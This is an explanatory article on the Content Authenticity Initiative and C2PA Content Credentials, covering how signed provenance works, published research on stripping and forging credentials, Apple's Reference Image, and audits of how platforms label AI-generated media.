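# Criticisms of the Content Authenticity Initiative: removed metadata, slow adoption and the liar's dividend

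## What Content Credentials are and what each side says about them

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a community of companies, newsrooms and other organisations, led by the software maker Adobe. It promotes attaching a signed history, called Content Credentials, to photographs, video and sound. This history can record which camera took a picture, when, what software edited it and whether generative AI was used to make or edit it. Supporters regard Content Credentials as a foundation for trust online. Critics say that they cannot detect a fake, that anyone can remove them, that most platforms ignore them, and that they may help liars dismiss genuine pictures that carry no record.

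Adobe announced the CAI in November 2019 with The New York Times Company and Twitter. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) proposed an attribution standard under which creators would identify themselves and show how far they had altered their work, so that the public could better decide "who and what to trust". The announcement does not use the word "deepfake". Microsoft and the BBC were running a similar effort, Project Origin, and in 2021 the two groups formed the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to unify their work, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

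People use the names C2PA, CAI and Content Credentials interchangeably, but they refer to different things. The C2PA writes the standard, the CAI promotes it and publishes free software for it, and Content Credentials are what a user sees, according to the IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. The CAI had over 4,000 members by January 2025. The C2PA is smaller and more formal, and in July 2026 its steering committee included Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Critics have noted that all five also offer image generators.

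### One photograph, from camera to viewer

When a photojournalist takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. A white paper from the C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion, two of them compulsory. One compulsory assertion records actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the record to that specific image.

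The hard binding is a cryptographic hash, a short number that the camera computes from the image data. SHA2-256, one of the functions in use, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same data always give the same hash, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash.

Next the camera gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that the device or its maker holds. In slightly simplified form, the camera stores *H(x)*, *A* and the signature *Sign(k, H(x), A)*, where *x* is the image, *H* the hash function, *A* the other assertions and *k* the private key. The camera usually embeds this bundle, called the manifest, in the image file. Nobody without the key can change the assertions or the hash and still have a matching signature.

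To establish whether the key can be trusted, a viewer's software checks its certificate, a digital document in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's holder. The C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities whose certificates are accepted. Web browsers use a similar system for secure sites.

Our photojournalist now crops the picture in Photoshop. The program checks the camera's manifest, keeps it inside a new one as an "ingredient", records the crop, hashes the cropped image and signs again. When a reader opens the file in a tool that understands Content Credentials, the tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one, checks the signature with the public key, and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. If all three checks pass, it shows an icon and the picture's history. The tool usually cannot repeat Photoshop's check on the uncropped original, because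 those pixels are not in the file, so it relies on Photoshop's record that the check succeeded at the time. The C2PA acknowledges this in its public explainer.

Now consider two ways of interfering with the file.

If someone changes a single pixel and leaves the manifest in place, the image's new hash no longer matches the stored one, and the check fails. Cropping the image in an old program that doesn't support the standard has the same effect, so a failed check doesn't show whether the edit was malicious.

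Someone deletes the manifest instead. There is then no hash to compare and no signature to check. What remains is an ordinary picture, like most others online, and the tool has nothing to warn about. The IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design", since a great deal of software strips metadata for legitimate reasons. (A stored copy of the manifest can sometimes be a remedy, if a hidden watermark in the picture leads back to it.)

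A valid credential establishes who signed the file and that the file has not changed since. Under the C2PA's current rules, the signer of a manifest is hardware or software, so the main signature identifies a camera or a program. A publisher that wants its own name on the picture adds a separate statement, with a separate certificate.

The C2PA says that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". Provenance is the history of who or what made a file, when, and how it changed. A photographer can stage a scene, and a genuine picture of one flood can circulate under a caption about another. A camera pointed at a screen will put a valid signature on a photograph of a fake, which is why Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a separate 3D check that the subject was a real object with depth and not a flat display.

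### The objection that credentials cannot detect fakes

A deepfake detector examines the pixels or sound of a file of unknown origin for traces of synthesis, while a Content Credentials reader looks for a declaration that somebody chose to attach. OpenAI's and Google's image generators attach a manifest declaring the use of AI, which a platform can use to label the image. If a forger uses a program that writes no manifest, the Content Credentials reader finds nothing, just as it would with an ordinary photo from an old phone.

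The objection that C2PA does not detect deepfakes is factually correct, and people close to the standard agree. The IPTC answers "No" to the question of whether it does. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, an outside technical review from 2025, also places AI detection outside the framework's scope. Whether this is a failing depends on what the system's makers set out to do.

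In *Durable Content Credentials*, the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) describes credentials as a tool for "good actors to prove the authenticity of their content". It responds to the criticism that signed metadata alone, or watermarks alone, may not stop misinformation by saying, "To be clear, we agree." Andy Parsons, who runs the content authenticity work at Adobe, wrote in the company's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) that credentials "are not a silver bullet". He repeated the phrase to the technology news site The Verge for *If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop, we wouldn't be drowning in it* (2026), and added that the standard "does solve a whole class of problems".

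The founding documents support his account, which might otherwise look like a retreat in response to criticism. MediaPost's *Adobe, NYT, Twitter Team To Authenticate Digital Content 'Attribution'* quotes the 2019 partners describing "an opt-in system" for creators and publishers. The C2PA states its goal as "global, opt-in, adoption" of provenance techniques. In the same place, it says that the result is no cure-all for misinformation and lists deepfake detection among the methods it is meant to complement. Under its guiding principles, producers can assert "any information they wish to disclose", and the standard must not require anyone's identity.

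There is a good reason for the opt-in rule. The C2PA names human-rights defenders and journalists in high-risk places among its users, and a compulsory record of who filmed what, and where, could get some of them killed. But the rule also lets propagandists leave the record off, a drawback the C2PA accepted from the start.

Press coverage was less careful than the specification. A day after the launch, Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Adobe, Twitter, New York Times join forces to fight fake content* (2019) described an initiative "aimed at ridding the internet of digital fakery". Shibu's *This Is How to Separate Fact From AI Fiction During Election Season*, an interview with Parsons in *Entrepreneur*, ran under a summary suggesting that content credentials could solve the problem of misleading AI pictures. Journalists wrote those lines, so it would be unfair to blame the CAI for them.

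Adobe's own words are harder to excuse. Amateur Photographer reported that when Adobe launched a browser extension for reading credentials, it warned that deepfakes were eroding trust and that general doubt "threatens democracy itself". The Content Authenticity Initiative says in one article that it is not offering a silver bullet, but a few lines later it offers consumers "a verifiable means to differentiate fact from fiction". According to the C2PA's explainer, provenance cannot do this by itself.

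Adobe seldom promised outright that Content Credentials would detect deepfakes, but it repeatedly promoted them as a remedy, and readers naturally concluded that they would. Jess Weatherbed's *Reality is losing the deepfake war* (The Verge, 2026) argues that promoters presented the standard as a rescue, though nobody had built it to be one. This is a fair criticism of the marketing but a weaker one of the standard, whose developers documented its limits.

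### The case on each side

Supporters start from the weakness of the alternative. "Detection is probabilistic at best," Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that sells authentication technology, told The Verge for *This system can sort real pictures from AI fakes* (2024). He doubted that any detector would reach 99.99 per cent accuracy in real time and at scale. Even if one did, a platform that received 100 million images a day would get 10,000 of them wrong daily. The NSA and its partners expect detection to remain necessary, but call it "a cat and mouse game". A better generator makes the detector's job harder and does nothing to the arithmetic of a signature, which either checks out or doesn't. (The certainty is narrow, of course. It covers the signature, and leaves the honesty of the signer to human judgement.)

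Detectors are also poor at countering claims that real footage is fake. Sam Gregory works at WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), he recalls that he and his colleagues began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, after a wave of claims that genuine footage from places like Syria was false. They wanted every camera to have a mode that could show what was real "in the face of denial". This was well before generative AI became a mass product, which gives the supporters' case an older and stronger basis than the deepfake scare. On this view, "AI or not?" is the wrong question to ask about a picture, because so many ordinary editing tools now contain AI. Paquin (2025) prefers "Where is this asset from?"

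Supporters expect signing to become routine. The Content Authenticity Initiative predicts that durable credentials will be "as expected as secure connections in web browsers". The comparison has merit, because a browser's padlock proved useful even though it certified only that the connection was secure and reached the domain in the address bar, not that a shop was honest. But browsers also pressed slower sites to adopt encryption by marking unencrypted pages as not secure. The C2PA says it does not intend unsigned media to be "universally less trusted", so it has disclaimed similar pressure.

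Critics think the comparison fails for a more basic reason, which is that people who want to deceive will never take part. The Verge calls the standard "a glorified honor system". Deceivers can choose a generator that leaves no mark, or delete the mark. An honest photographer's credential, meanwhile, may be lost when a platform processes the upload, or survive but never be shown to viewers. Ben Colman, head of the detection company Reality Defender, told the site that relying on labels and watermarks assumes that malicious content comes from a few specific tools. Colman sells the rival product, as Ibrahim sells this one, but his point holds regardless of his authority. If only cooperative people attach credentials, a missing credential can't distinguish a forger from an honest photographer, because most honest photographers don't attach them either.

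The Verge also questions the motives of the companies that steer the C2PA. Several of them make money from generating synthetic media, and membership lets them point to a safeguard while the amount of synthetic media grows. How serious this is depends on whether the safeguard works, which can't be determined from the companies' motives.

Both sides now agree that a credential does not prove a picture true and that a missing one does not prove it false. They disagree about whether credentials survive ordinary handling and resist forgery, whether platforms and devices show them to anyone, and how people will interpret a picture that has none.

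## Whether credentials can be removed or forged

Manifests are easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file that doesn't include the original's manifest. Converting a picture to another format also removes the manifest if the converter doesn't copy it. The news site The Decoder lost the credentials of a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, by saving a copy instead of using the download button. The C2PA concedes in its security guidance that the standard "does not offer any protection against the complete removal of C2PA manifests".

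In August 2024 The Verge wrote that there was "currently no solution" for screenshots. The CAI says that there is one.

### Getting a lost manifest back

The Content Authenticity Initiative calls its remedy durable Content Credentials. Before publication, the photojournalist's software hides a watermark in the pixels of the flood photograph. A watermark can hold very little data, so this one carries only a short identifier and a pointer to where the manifest will be stored. The software then computes a fingerprint, a code based on how the picture looks, which hardly changes when someone shrinks or recompresses the picture. Finally, the software writes the identifier and the fingerprint into the manifest, signs it, embeds one copy in the file and stores another online.

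Now a reader comes across a screenshot of the photograph. Recovery goes like this:

1. The reader's software decodes the watermark and obtains the identifier.
2. It uses the identifier to fetch the stored manifest.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the screenshot and compares it with the one in the manifest.
4. It verifies the manifest's signature.

The fingerprint comparison guards against a copied watermark. If a forger copies the watermark from the flood photograph into a fake, it will lead to the photograph's manifest, but the fingerprints won't match because the fake looks different. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* explains that the forger can't replace the stored fingerprint either, because the signature covers it.

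In principle, then, The Verge was too pessimistic, but recovering credentials from a screenshot works only if someone watermarked or fingerprinted the picture before it circulated and stored its manifest online. The person viewing the screenshot also needs software that looks up the manifest. If a camera only embeds a manifest, later software has nothing to find. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a browser extension or an app doing the lookup, and most people will never install one. Different companies also use different watermarks. Adobe and the watermarking firm Digimarc have demonstrated a single extension that reads both of theirs, using a second, open-source watermark to identify which company's decoder to use.

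Remote storage also reduces privacy, since anyone who wants to be able to recover credentials must leave a record of the picture on somebody's server. The CAI concedes that this won't suit everyone. It suggests that a photojournalist who puts privacy first should store nothing online and keep the manifest intact from camera to publisher, though any screenshot of the pictures will then lack credentials.

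The CAI's articles say that recovery takes a few milliseconds but give no success rate. The closest figures are in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a watermark survives ordinary handling. The team generated 500 AI images, hid a 256-bit watermark in each with Meta's Pixel Seal, and then altered the images in three ways. After JPEG compression, the decoder read an average of 99.8 per cent of the bits correctly. The lowest result for any image was 90.2 per cent after a 10 per cent crop and 90.6 per cent after a simulated screenshot (shrinking, compressing and enlarging again). The team counted anything above 75 per cent as a detection, and every watermark met that threshold.

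But recognising a watermark is easier than reading an identifier from it. In the worst image, about 25 of the 256 bits were read incorrectly. Unless the code can correct such errors, the resulting identifier will lead to the wrong record or to none. Nemecek and colleagues did not test the lookup, as they had no reason to.

Watermarks are less reliable against deliberate removal than against accidental damage. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, cites recent methods that remove invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture. The researchers expect the most capable attackers, such as those working for states, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

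### Which results are reliable

Microsoft co-founded the C2PA, so its researchers have no obvious motive to disparage the standard. Young and colleagues imagined a file with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, created and signed in a secure data centre, and worked out 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might find after various edits, errors and attacks. Only 20 of these deserve high confidence. In those cases, either the file still has its manifest and the signature and hash check out, or the manifest is gone but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. A fingerprint match alone never deserves high confidence, because different pictures can produce the same fingerprint.

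Requiring an exact match is a problem for durable credentials, because a screenshot contains different data from the original and its hash cannot match, however well the watermark survives. The CAI's procedure accepts a visual resemblance instead. Young and colleagues put such a result in their low-confidence group, since somebody may have edited the picture, and they recommend that public tools either omit it or mark it clearly as weaker. The CAI can therefore handle screenshots, but the result is a lead for an investigator, not proof that this is the picture the photographer signed. A small change, such as to the number on a house or a badge, might leave the fingerprint close enough to pass.

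The same study also looks at attacks other than removal. Attackers can add or alter a manifest or watermark to falsely attribute a file to someone. They can also flood a checking service until it stops working, perhaps just before they release disinformation. The attack that should worry photographers most requires no forgery. Someone opens a genuine photograph in an AI tool and uses "fill" or "erase" on an insignificant detail. The tool signs the result and accurately records that AI modified part of it. A crude checker that reads only the watermark then reports the picture as AI-generated or modified, which makes a real event look fake.

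Young and colleagues would counter this by showing viewers a thumbnail of the original with the edited region marked. Viewers could then see, for example, that AI changed a patch of sky but not the people. This is a sensible remedy, but it takes up more space than a one-word label.

Something similar can happen without an attacker. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's checker for its own AI watermark, SynthID, had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google has since updated the tool. Young and colleagues note that photo apps can apply AI touch-ups without telling the user, so some of the flags may have been correct despite the denials.

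Nemecek and colleagues mainly studied the opposite deception, making an AI image look like human work. They signed each of their 500 watermarked AI images twice, using the CAI's free software. One manifest declared that an AI model had created the image. The other recorded only that somebody had edited it in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field for the type of source, which the C2PA's opt-in rules permit.

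The team then submitted one of the images to the CAI's Verify website. With the accurate manifest attached, the site identified the image as AI-generated. With the other manifest, it displayed the image as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The watermark in the pixels still marked the image as synthetic, but Verify checks signatures and doesn't read watermarks.

It did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They argue that a forger could avoid the warning by opening an AI image in a trusted program such as Photoshop, editing it lightly and exporting it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, so the experiment is better evidence that the two checks can disagree than that a forger could easily exploit the disagreement.

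One fix is to run both checks and compare the results. This sorted all 3,500 of the team's test images correctly, but unlike a newsroom checking an unknown image, the team had chosen the watermark and had the decoder. Microsoft's own procedure would also miss these files, because it stops as soon as a manifest validates, on the assumption that the signer deserves trust.

### Forged signatures

Forgers look for a certificate that people will trust or a device that will sign whatever they give it. Nobody in these disputes has broken the signature's cryptography.

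Neal Krawetz, who runs the image-forensics site Hacker Factor, pointed out that anyone can make a certificate and write any name in it. In *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* he presented an AI-generated picture with a forged Nikon signature. He could change the camera details, the attribution, the location, the time and the signature itself. He wrote that Microsoft "will sign anything" after getting it to add a second signature around the forged Nikon one.

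The C2PA has responded with a trust list and, since 2025, a conformance programme. A certificate authority can join the list if it meets the C2PA's certificate policy, and a separate list covers the services that confirm when a file was signed. The programme certifies cameras, editing software and checking tools, and now assigns security levels to certificates. These measures deal reasonably well with home-made certificates, which now trigger the kind of warning that Nemecek and colleagues received, but they don't stop a genuine camera from signing something it shouldn't.

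In September 2025, days after Nikon released a signing feature for its Z6 III, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could sign images it had not taken. It could combine several raw images, including one from a camera without the feature, and sign the result, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). He then made it sign an AI image. Nikon, which had described the feature as a beta, suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

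Revocation is supposed to be the safeguard in such cases. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* described two weaknesses in it. Cameras that already had the new firmware and stayed offline kept signing photos. The online checking tools also didn't check by default whether a certificate was still valid, and Nikon could not change that default.

Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but the second flaw remained the following spring. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested Horshack's AI image months after the revocation. Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

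Krawetz is a long-standing critic of the standard, but his co-authors include academic security researchers and a member of the US National Security Agency. The team went beyond the Nikon case and built a formal model of the C2PA's protocols to find out what an attacker could do without breaking any cryptography. They found that the specification makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons. It also forbids checking tools from downloading a complete list of revoked certificates and allows only an online query, though the team thinks downloading the list would protect privacy better.

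The model also showed that the signed data doesn't refer to the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp and the tools will display the new date. The Pixel 10 Pro puts location data in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, and the team inserted a false location that a certified checker displayed without a warning. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that the conformance programme relies largely on what manufacturers report about themselves and doesn't examine their source code.

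The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence. The standard's committee can fix most of these faults and has fixed some. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include several of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the researchers' remaining concerns.

### The Pixel forgery

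A problem that was harder to fix emerged in August 2026. Google had described its Pixel Camera app as the best-protected of its kind. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, reported that the app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in the conformance programme, and that Android was the only mobile platform whose apps could reach it. The security researcher David Buchanan chose the app as his target for that reason.

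In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture with a valid credential that described it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also posted a video that YouTube wrongly labelled "captured with a camera".

The Pixel keeps its signing key inside a security chip. Buchanan never extracted the key and didn't need to, because anyone who gains full control of the phone's operating system can make the chip sign any file. Google's remote check on the phone's integrity can't reliably detect an intruder who got in through a security flaw. An intruder can therefore put a real Pixel signature on a false statement, and a tool that examines the signature will find nothing wrong with it.

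Google can eventually patch software flaws, but Buchanan's larger claim is that cheap physical attacks also give control of a phone, and that updates mostly can't fix them in phones already sold. His own tests qualify this a little. His attack stopped working on a Samsung phone after a security update, so phone design makes some difference. He adds that governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile undisclosed flaws. This is especially worrying because they could use such flaws to fake photographic evidence.

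Buchanan says that the relevant parties had at least 90 days' notice. On the day he published, the label disappeared from the YouTube video, and he presumed that Google had removed it by hand. Neither Google nor the C2PA appears to have replied formally. The C2PA's ratings describe degrees of assurance and don't promise that a device is unbreakable, but a reader who sees "captured with a camera" can't tell from those words how strong the assurance is.

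Young and colleagues had warned in January that conventional offline devices couldn't support high-confidence results, and they called for secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a device's hardware. The Pixel forgery suggests that a device must both protect the key and prevent the operating system from influencing what the key signs.

### Apple's Reference Image

Apple (2026) took that approach with Reference Image, an optional camera mode that arrived on the iPhone 18 Pro in September. It works outside the C2PA's trust system because, in Apple's view, C2PA-based systems attach their records after capture. Apple argues that a compromise anywhere in the chain of edits can then corrupt those records, and that the viewer has no way to detect it.

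In Apple's system, the image sensor signs the photo. Each sensor generates its own private key in the factory, and the key never leaves the sensor, as Gregory explains. When the photographer switches to the new mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware can't modify the pixels, and it signs them before the operating system receives them. Apple's servers supply one timestamp from before the shot and another from after it, so the photo must have been taken between the two. Apple calls the resulting package a secure digital negative.

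Raw sensor data has to be processed into a viewable picture, however. If the photographer asks for this, the phone sends the negative to Apple's cloud, which checks the signatures, carries out the minimum processing and signs the finished picture with Apple's key. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two pictures came from one phone. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version of the shot, and the Reference Image will show what the sensor recorded. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that, in case of failures, it can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from a particular sensor.

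This is designed to block the route that Buchanan used, because control of the phone's software no longer gives control over what the sensor signs. However, the system depends on one company. Apple makes the sensor's certificate, runs the servers and decides what to revoke, although outside experts can inspect the software that develops the negatives. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised the same worry about the promise of anonymity, which also depends on Apple's cloud.

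They also raised the trick of photographing a fake on a screen, which Sony's 3D check is meant to catch. Before the launch, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control of both hardware and software might push attackers towards this trick. Apple guarantees "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", and a photograph of a monitor meets that description. Apple does run a secret AI model over the raw data to look for signs of fraud. Gregory notes that specialist capture apps have checked for photographed screens for some time, but that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its model checks for them.

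## Whether platforms and device makers use them

Even if nobody forges or deletes the credential on the flood photograph, a reader will see it only if the camera signs the picture, the file reaches the platform with its manifest inside, the platform reads the manifest, and the platform then keeps it and shows the result. If any step fails, the reader sees an ordinary picture. If each of the four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 41 per cent of photographs would reach readers with their credentials visible. A company that says it "supports" Content Credentials may mean just one of these steps.

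### The Verge's reporting from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 Jess Weatherbed of The Verge examined why platforms weren't using the standard and found gaps in support from cameras to social media. Few cameras signed pictures. Leica's M11-P did, as did some Sony models after a firmware update, but Nikon and Canon had mostly not delivered the support they had promised. Phones lacked support, and neither Apple nor Google answered her questions. Photoshop and Lightroom could write credentials, but the rival editors Affinity Photo and GIMP could not. X and Reddit displayed nothing. Facebook and Instagram checked for credentials only to flag AI, so genuine photographs got no mark.

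Her best example was the photograph of Donald Trump raising his fist after the attempt on his life. It was taken with a Sony camera that supported the standard, but people who saw it on X or Reddit had no access to its history. Even The New York Times, which helped launch the CAI, didn't show readers the credentials it had used to authenticate a picture.

Weatherbed still thought that signed labels were "likely the best approach we currently have" for telling real, altered and generated pictures apart at scale. Andy Parsons of Adobe told her that "we're still in the early stage of adoption" and that this was how standards normally spread. He also called the specification "locked" and "robust", but the C2PA has since kept revising it and researchers have kept finding weaknesses in it.

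Adoption could fairly be described as early-stage in 2024. Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* reported that year that camera makers accounting for more than 90 per cent of the industry had committed to credentials, that Amazon and Meta had joined the C2PA's steering committee, and that TikTok and LinkedIn would label AI content. Much of this consisted of memberships and plans, though the US Department of Defense was already publishing pictures with an icon that visitors could click. In October YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label, which The Verge's *YouTube takes a baby step toward labeling authentic video* (2024) said indicates that footage and sound came from a real camera and were not altered.

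OpenAI sits on the C2PA's steering committee, and its video app, Sora, attaches credentials to every clip. In *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, Weatherbed admitted in October 2025 that she had covered the CAI for three years and still took weeks to notice the credentials. She found no label on any Sora video she saw reposted to X, Instagram or TikTok. One fake security-camera clip, of a man catching a baby who had fallen from a window, drew almost two million views on TikTok, and thousands of commenters asked whether it was real.

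"The honor system C2PA has relied upon so far isn't working," she wrote. Parsons pointed to "meaningful progress across the industry". But her examples don't always show who was at fault. Somebody had apparently blurred the visible Sora watermark on the baby clip, and may well have lost or removed the manifest before TikTok received the file.

By February 2026 she was blunter, telling The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that "this has failed", meaning credentials as a general safeguard against AI fakes. She credited Adobe with a system that helps creative people prove how they made their work, and thought it might still help viewers on some platforms.

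Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, proposed that camera makers should sign images at capture. In response, The Verge pointed out that this system already existed and that Instagram was using it badly. Instagram's "AI info" label appeared in tiny text under the account name, where a song title could replace it. Users had to open a menu to read the details, and the label might not appear on the desktop site. Parsons said that visible credentials were coming "more slowly than any of us would like".

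In May Google announced that Chrome and Google Search would check images for both Content Credentials and its own SynthID watermark. Weatherbed (2026), in *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems*, called this the sort of collaboration people had been waiting for, because a browser can display a credential that a website ignores. It can't display one that the website has stripped, so the watermark may prove more useful. OpenAI said it would add SynthID to its images as well. Google also said that Instagram would start using credentials to tag photographs taken with a camera, but Meta didn't answer Weatherbed's questions about how.

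### What happened when reporters uploaded AI content

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that its manifest included the words "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The description called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

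In this test OpenAI had signed the file and the reporters had checked the manifest, so the platforms were at fault when none of them kept the credential. Seven showed nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had read it. One clip is a tiny sample, but platforms process uploads automatically, so a second clip would probably have done no better. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would label AI video, Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard.

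YouTube's clip ended up with a label but no manifest. A platform can read a manifest during upload, record "AI" in its own database, and discard the manifest when it converts the video for streaming. Viewers then have to trust the label because they can't check the signature or see which program made the clip, and anyone who downloads the video gets a file without the manifest. A label may not come from credentials at all, since platforms also add labels when an uploader ticks a box or when their software finds a watermark.

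Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool and no others. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

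Parsons conceded to Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent" and that platforms sometimes read the data only for internal purposes. "We expect adoption of display to increase in the coming months," he said.

In March 2026 Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. In *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, the IPTC then identified where the labelling failed. OpenAI's and Google's manifests follow different versions of the standard. Meta AI instead declares the use of AI in an ordinary metadata field, listed in the table as the IPTC tag.

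| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Manifests from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's manifests and Meta's IPTC tag, but not Google's manifests |
| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI, but not Meta's IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's IPTC tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some of Meta's IPTC tags, but apparently no C2PA manifests |

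LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two generators out of three, which would give each a score of 67 per cent if the sample was evenly divided. The problem was therefore mostly that platforms failed to read the metadata, though Meta's generator also apparently wrote no Content Credentials. Instagram seemed not to look for C2PA manifests at all, even though its owner helps to steer the C2PA. The IPTC recommends that every generator write the declaration in both places, which would be a simple fix for several of these gaps.

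Parsons's forecast therefore came true, though modestly. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in October, and the best score rose from 55 to 67 per cent. But Indicator found that Google had begun to attach credentials more consistently, so some of the gain may have come from better signing rather than from changes in what platforms display. The two samples also differed, and both audits counted AI labels of any origin, so their scores probably overstate how often people can see a credential.

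These tests measured how well platforms flag AI-generated content. None used a signed photograph from a camera, so they don't show what would happen to the flood photograph, which is closer to what the CAI's founders had in mind.

The CAI's own account, *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, is more positive. It counts more than 6,000 members and describes 2025 as a turning point, citing Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera, the new conformance programme and Google's Pixel 10, which brought signing to ordinary phone users. These are real gains since 2024, when Weatherbed found no phone that signed, but they all concern making credentials or checking that products follow the standard. The CAI says only that viewers are coming to understand credentials "little by little", and it gives no figure for how often platforms show them.

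When TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that the company had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, using a mixture of Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools. C2PA didn't break the figure down by method or estimate how much AI content went unlabelled. A platform as large as TikTok could label 3 billion items and still miss two in three, the share it missed in Indicator's March sample.

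YouTube made its AI labels more prominent during 2026 and began to label some undisclosed photorealistic AI content automatically, according to *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026). YouTube's score may have improved since the audit.

### Why adoption is slow

Other platforms learned from Meta's experience in 2024 to be careful. Meta began labelling pictures on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI" when their metadata recorded the use of an AI tool. Photoshop writes such records automatically, so photographers who had only retouched real pictures were furious to find them labelled as though a machine had produced them. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later made the label harder to spot.

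The metadata may have been accurate in these cases, but a three-word label under a username can't show how much of a picture was edited. Truepic's Mounir Ibrahim told The Verge that the technical architecture was ready but that the industry still needed research on how to present the results. Weatherbed believes that the backlash made platforms timid and that Meta is now waiting to see whether anyone else does better.

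Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached credentials to a picture only if the user had edited it with AI. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* called this backward, because credentials were originally meant to let people prove that a photograph was real. PetaPixel also blamed the CAI for giving its members poor guidance and for shifting its marketing towards AI labels as public worry about AI grew. In February 2026, the host of *Decoder* said that Samsung phones still didn't attach credentials to ordinary pictures.

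PetaPixel asked every camera maker why it was hesitating. The manufacturers were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, and the publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. The site also tried Digimarc's browser extension for viewing credentials for two weeks and found it "mostly useless" because hardly any photographs online had them. Older equipment also slows adoption, since few photographers will buy a new camera for this feature alone, and Weatherbed put the chance that an existing model could receive it through an update at about 50/50. Apple has taken a separate approach with Reference Image.

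Critics most often blame financial incentives for platforms' poor labelling. Google and Meta run the sites where their own generators' output circulates, which Weatherbed thinks gives them little reason to label it well. A prominent label can make a video seem low-quality, annoy the person who posted it and reduce the time people spend watching. The IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will.

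The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly good. It's hard to think of a technical reason why Instagram would ignore manifests that LinkedIn can read. In March, Meta's Oversight Board urged the company to "employ its own tools" against deceptive AI content. Meta responded in July with Content Seal, a new watermark for images from its latest model. The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* reports that the watermark was mentioned almost as a footnote to the generator's launch.

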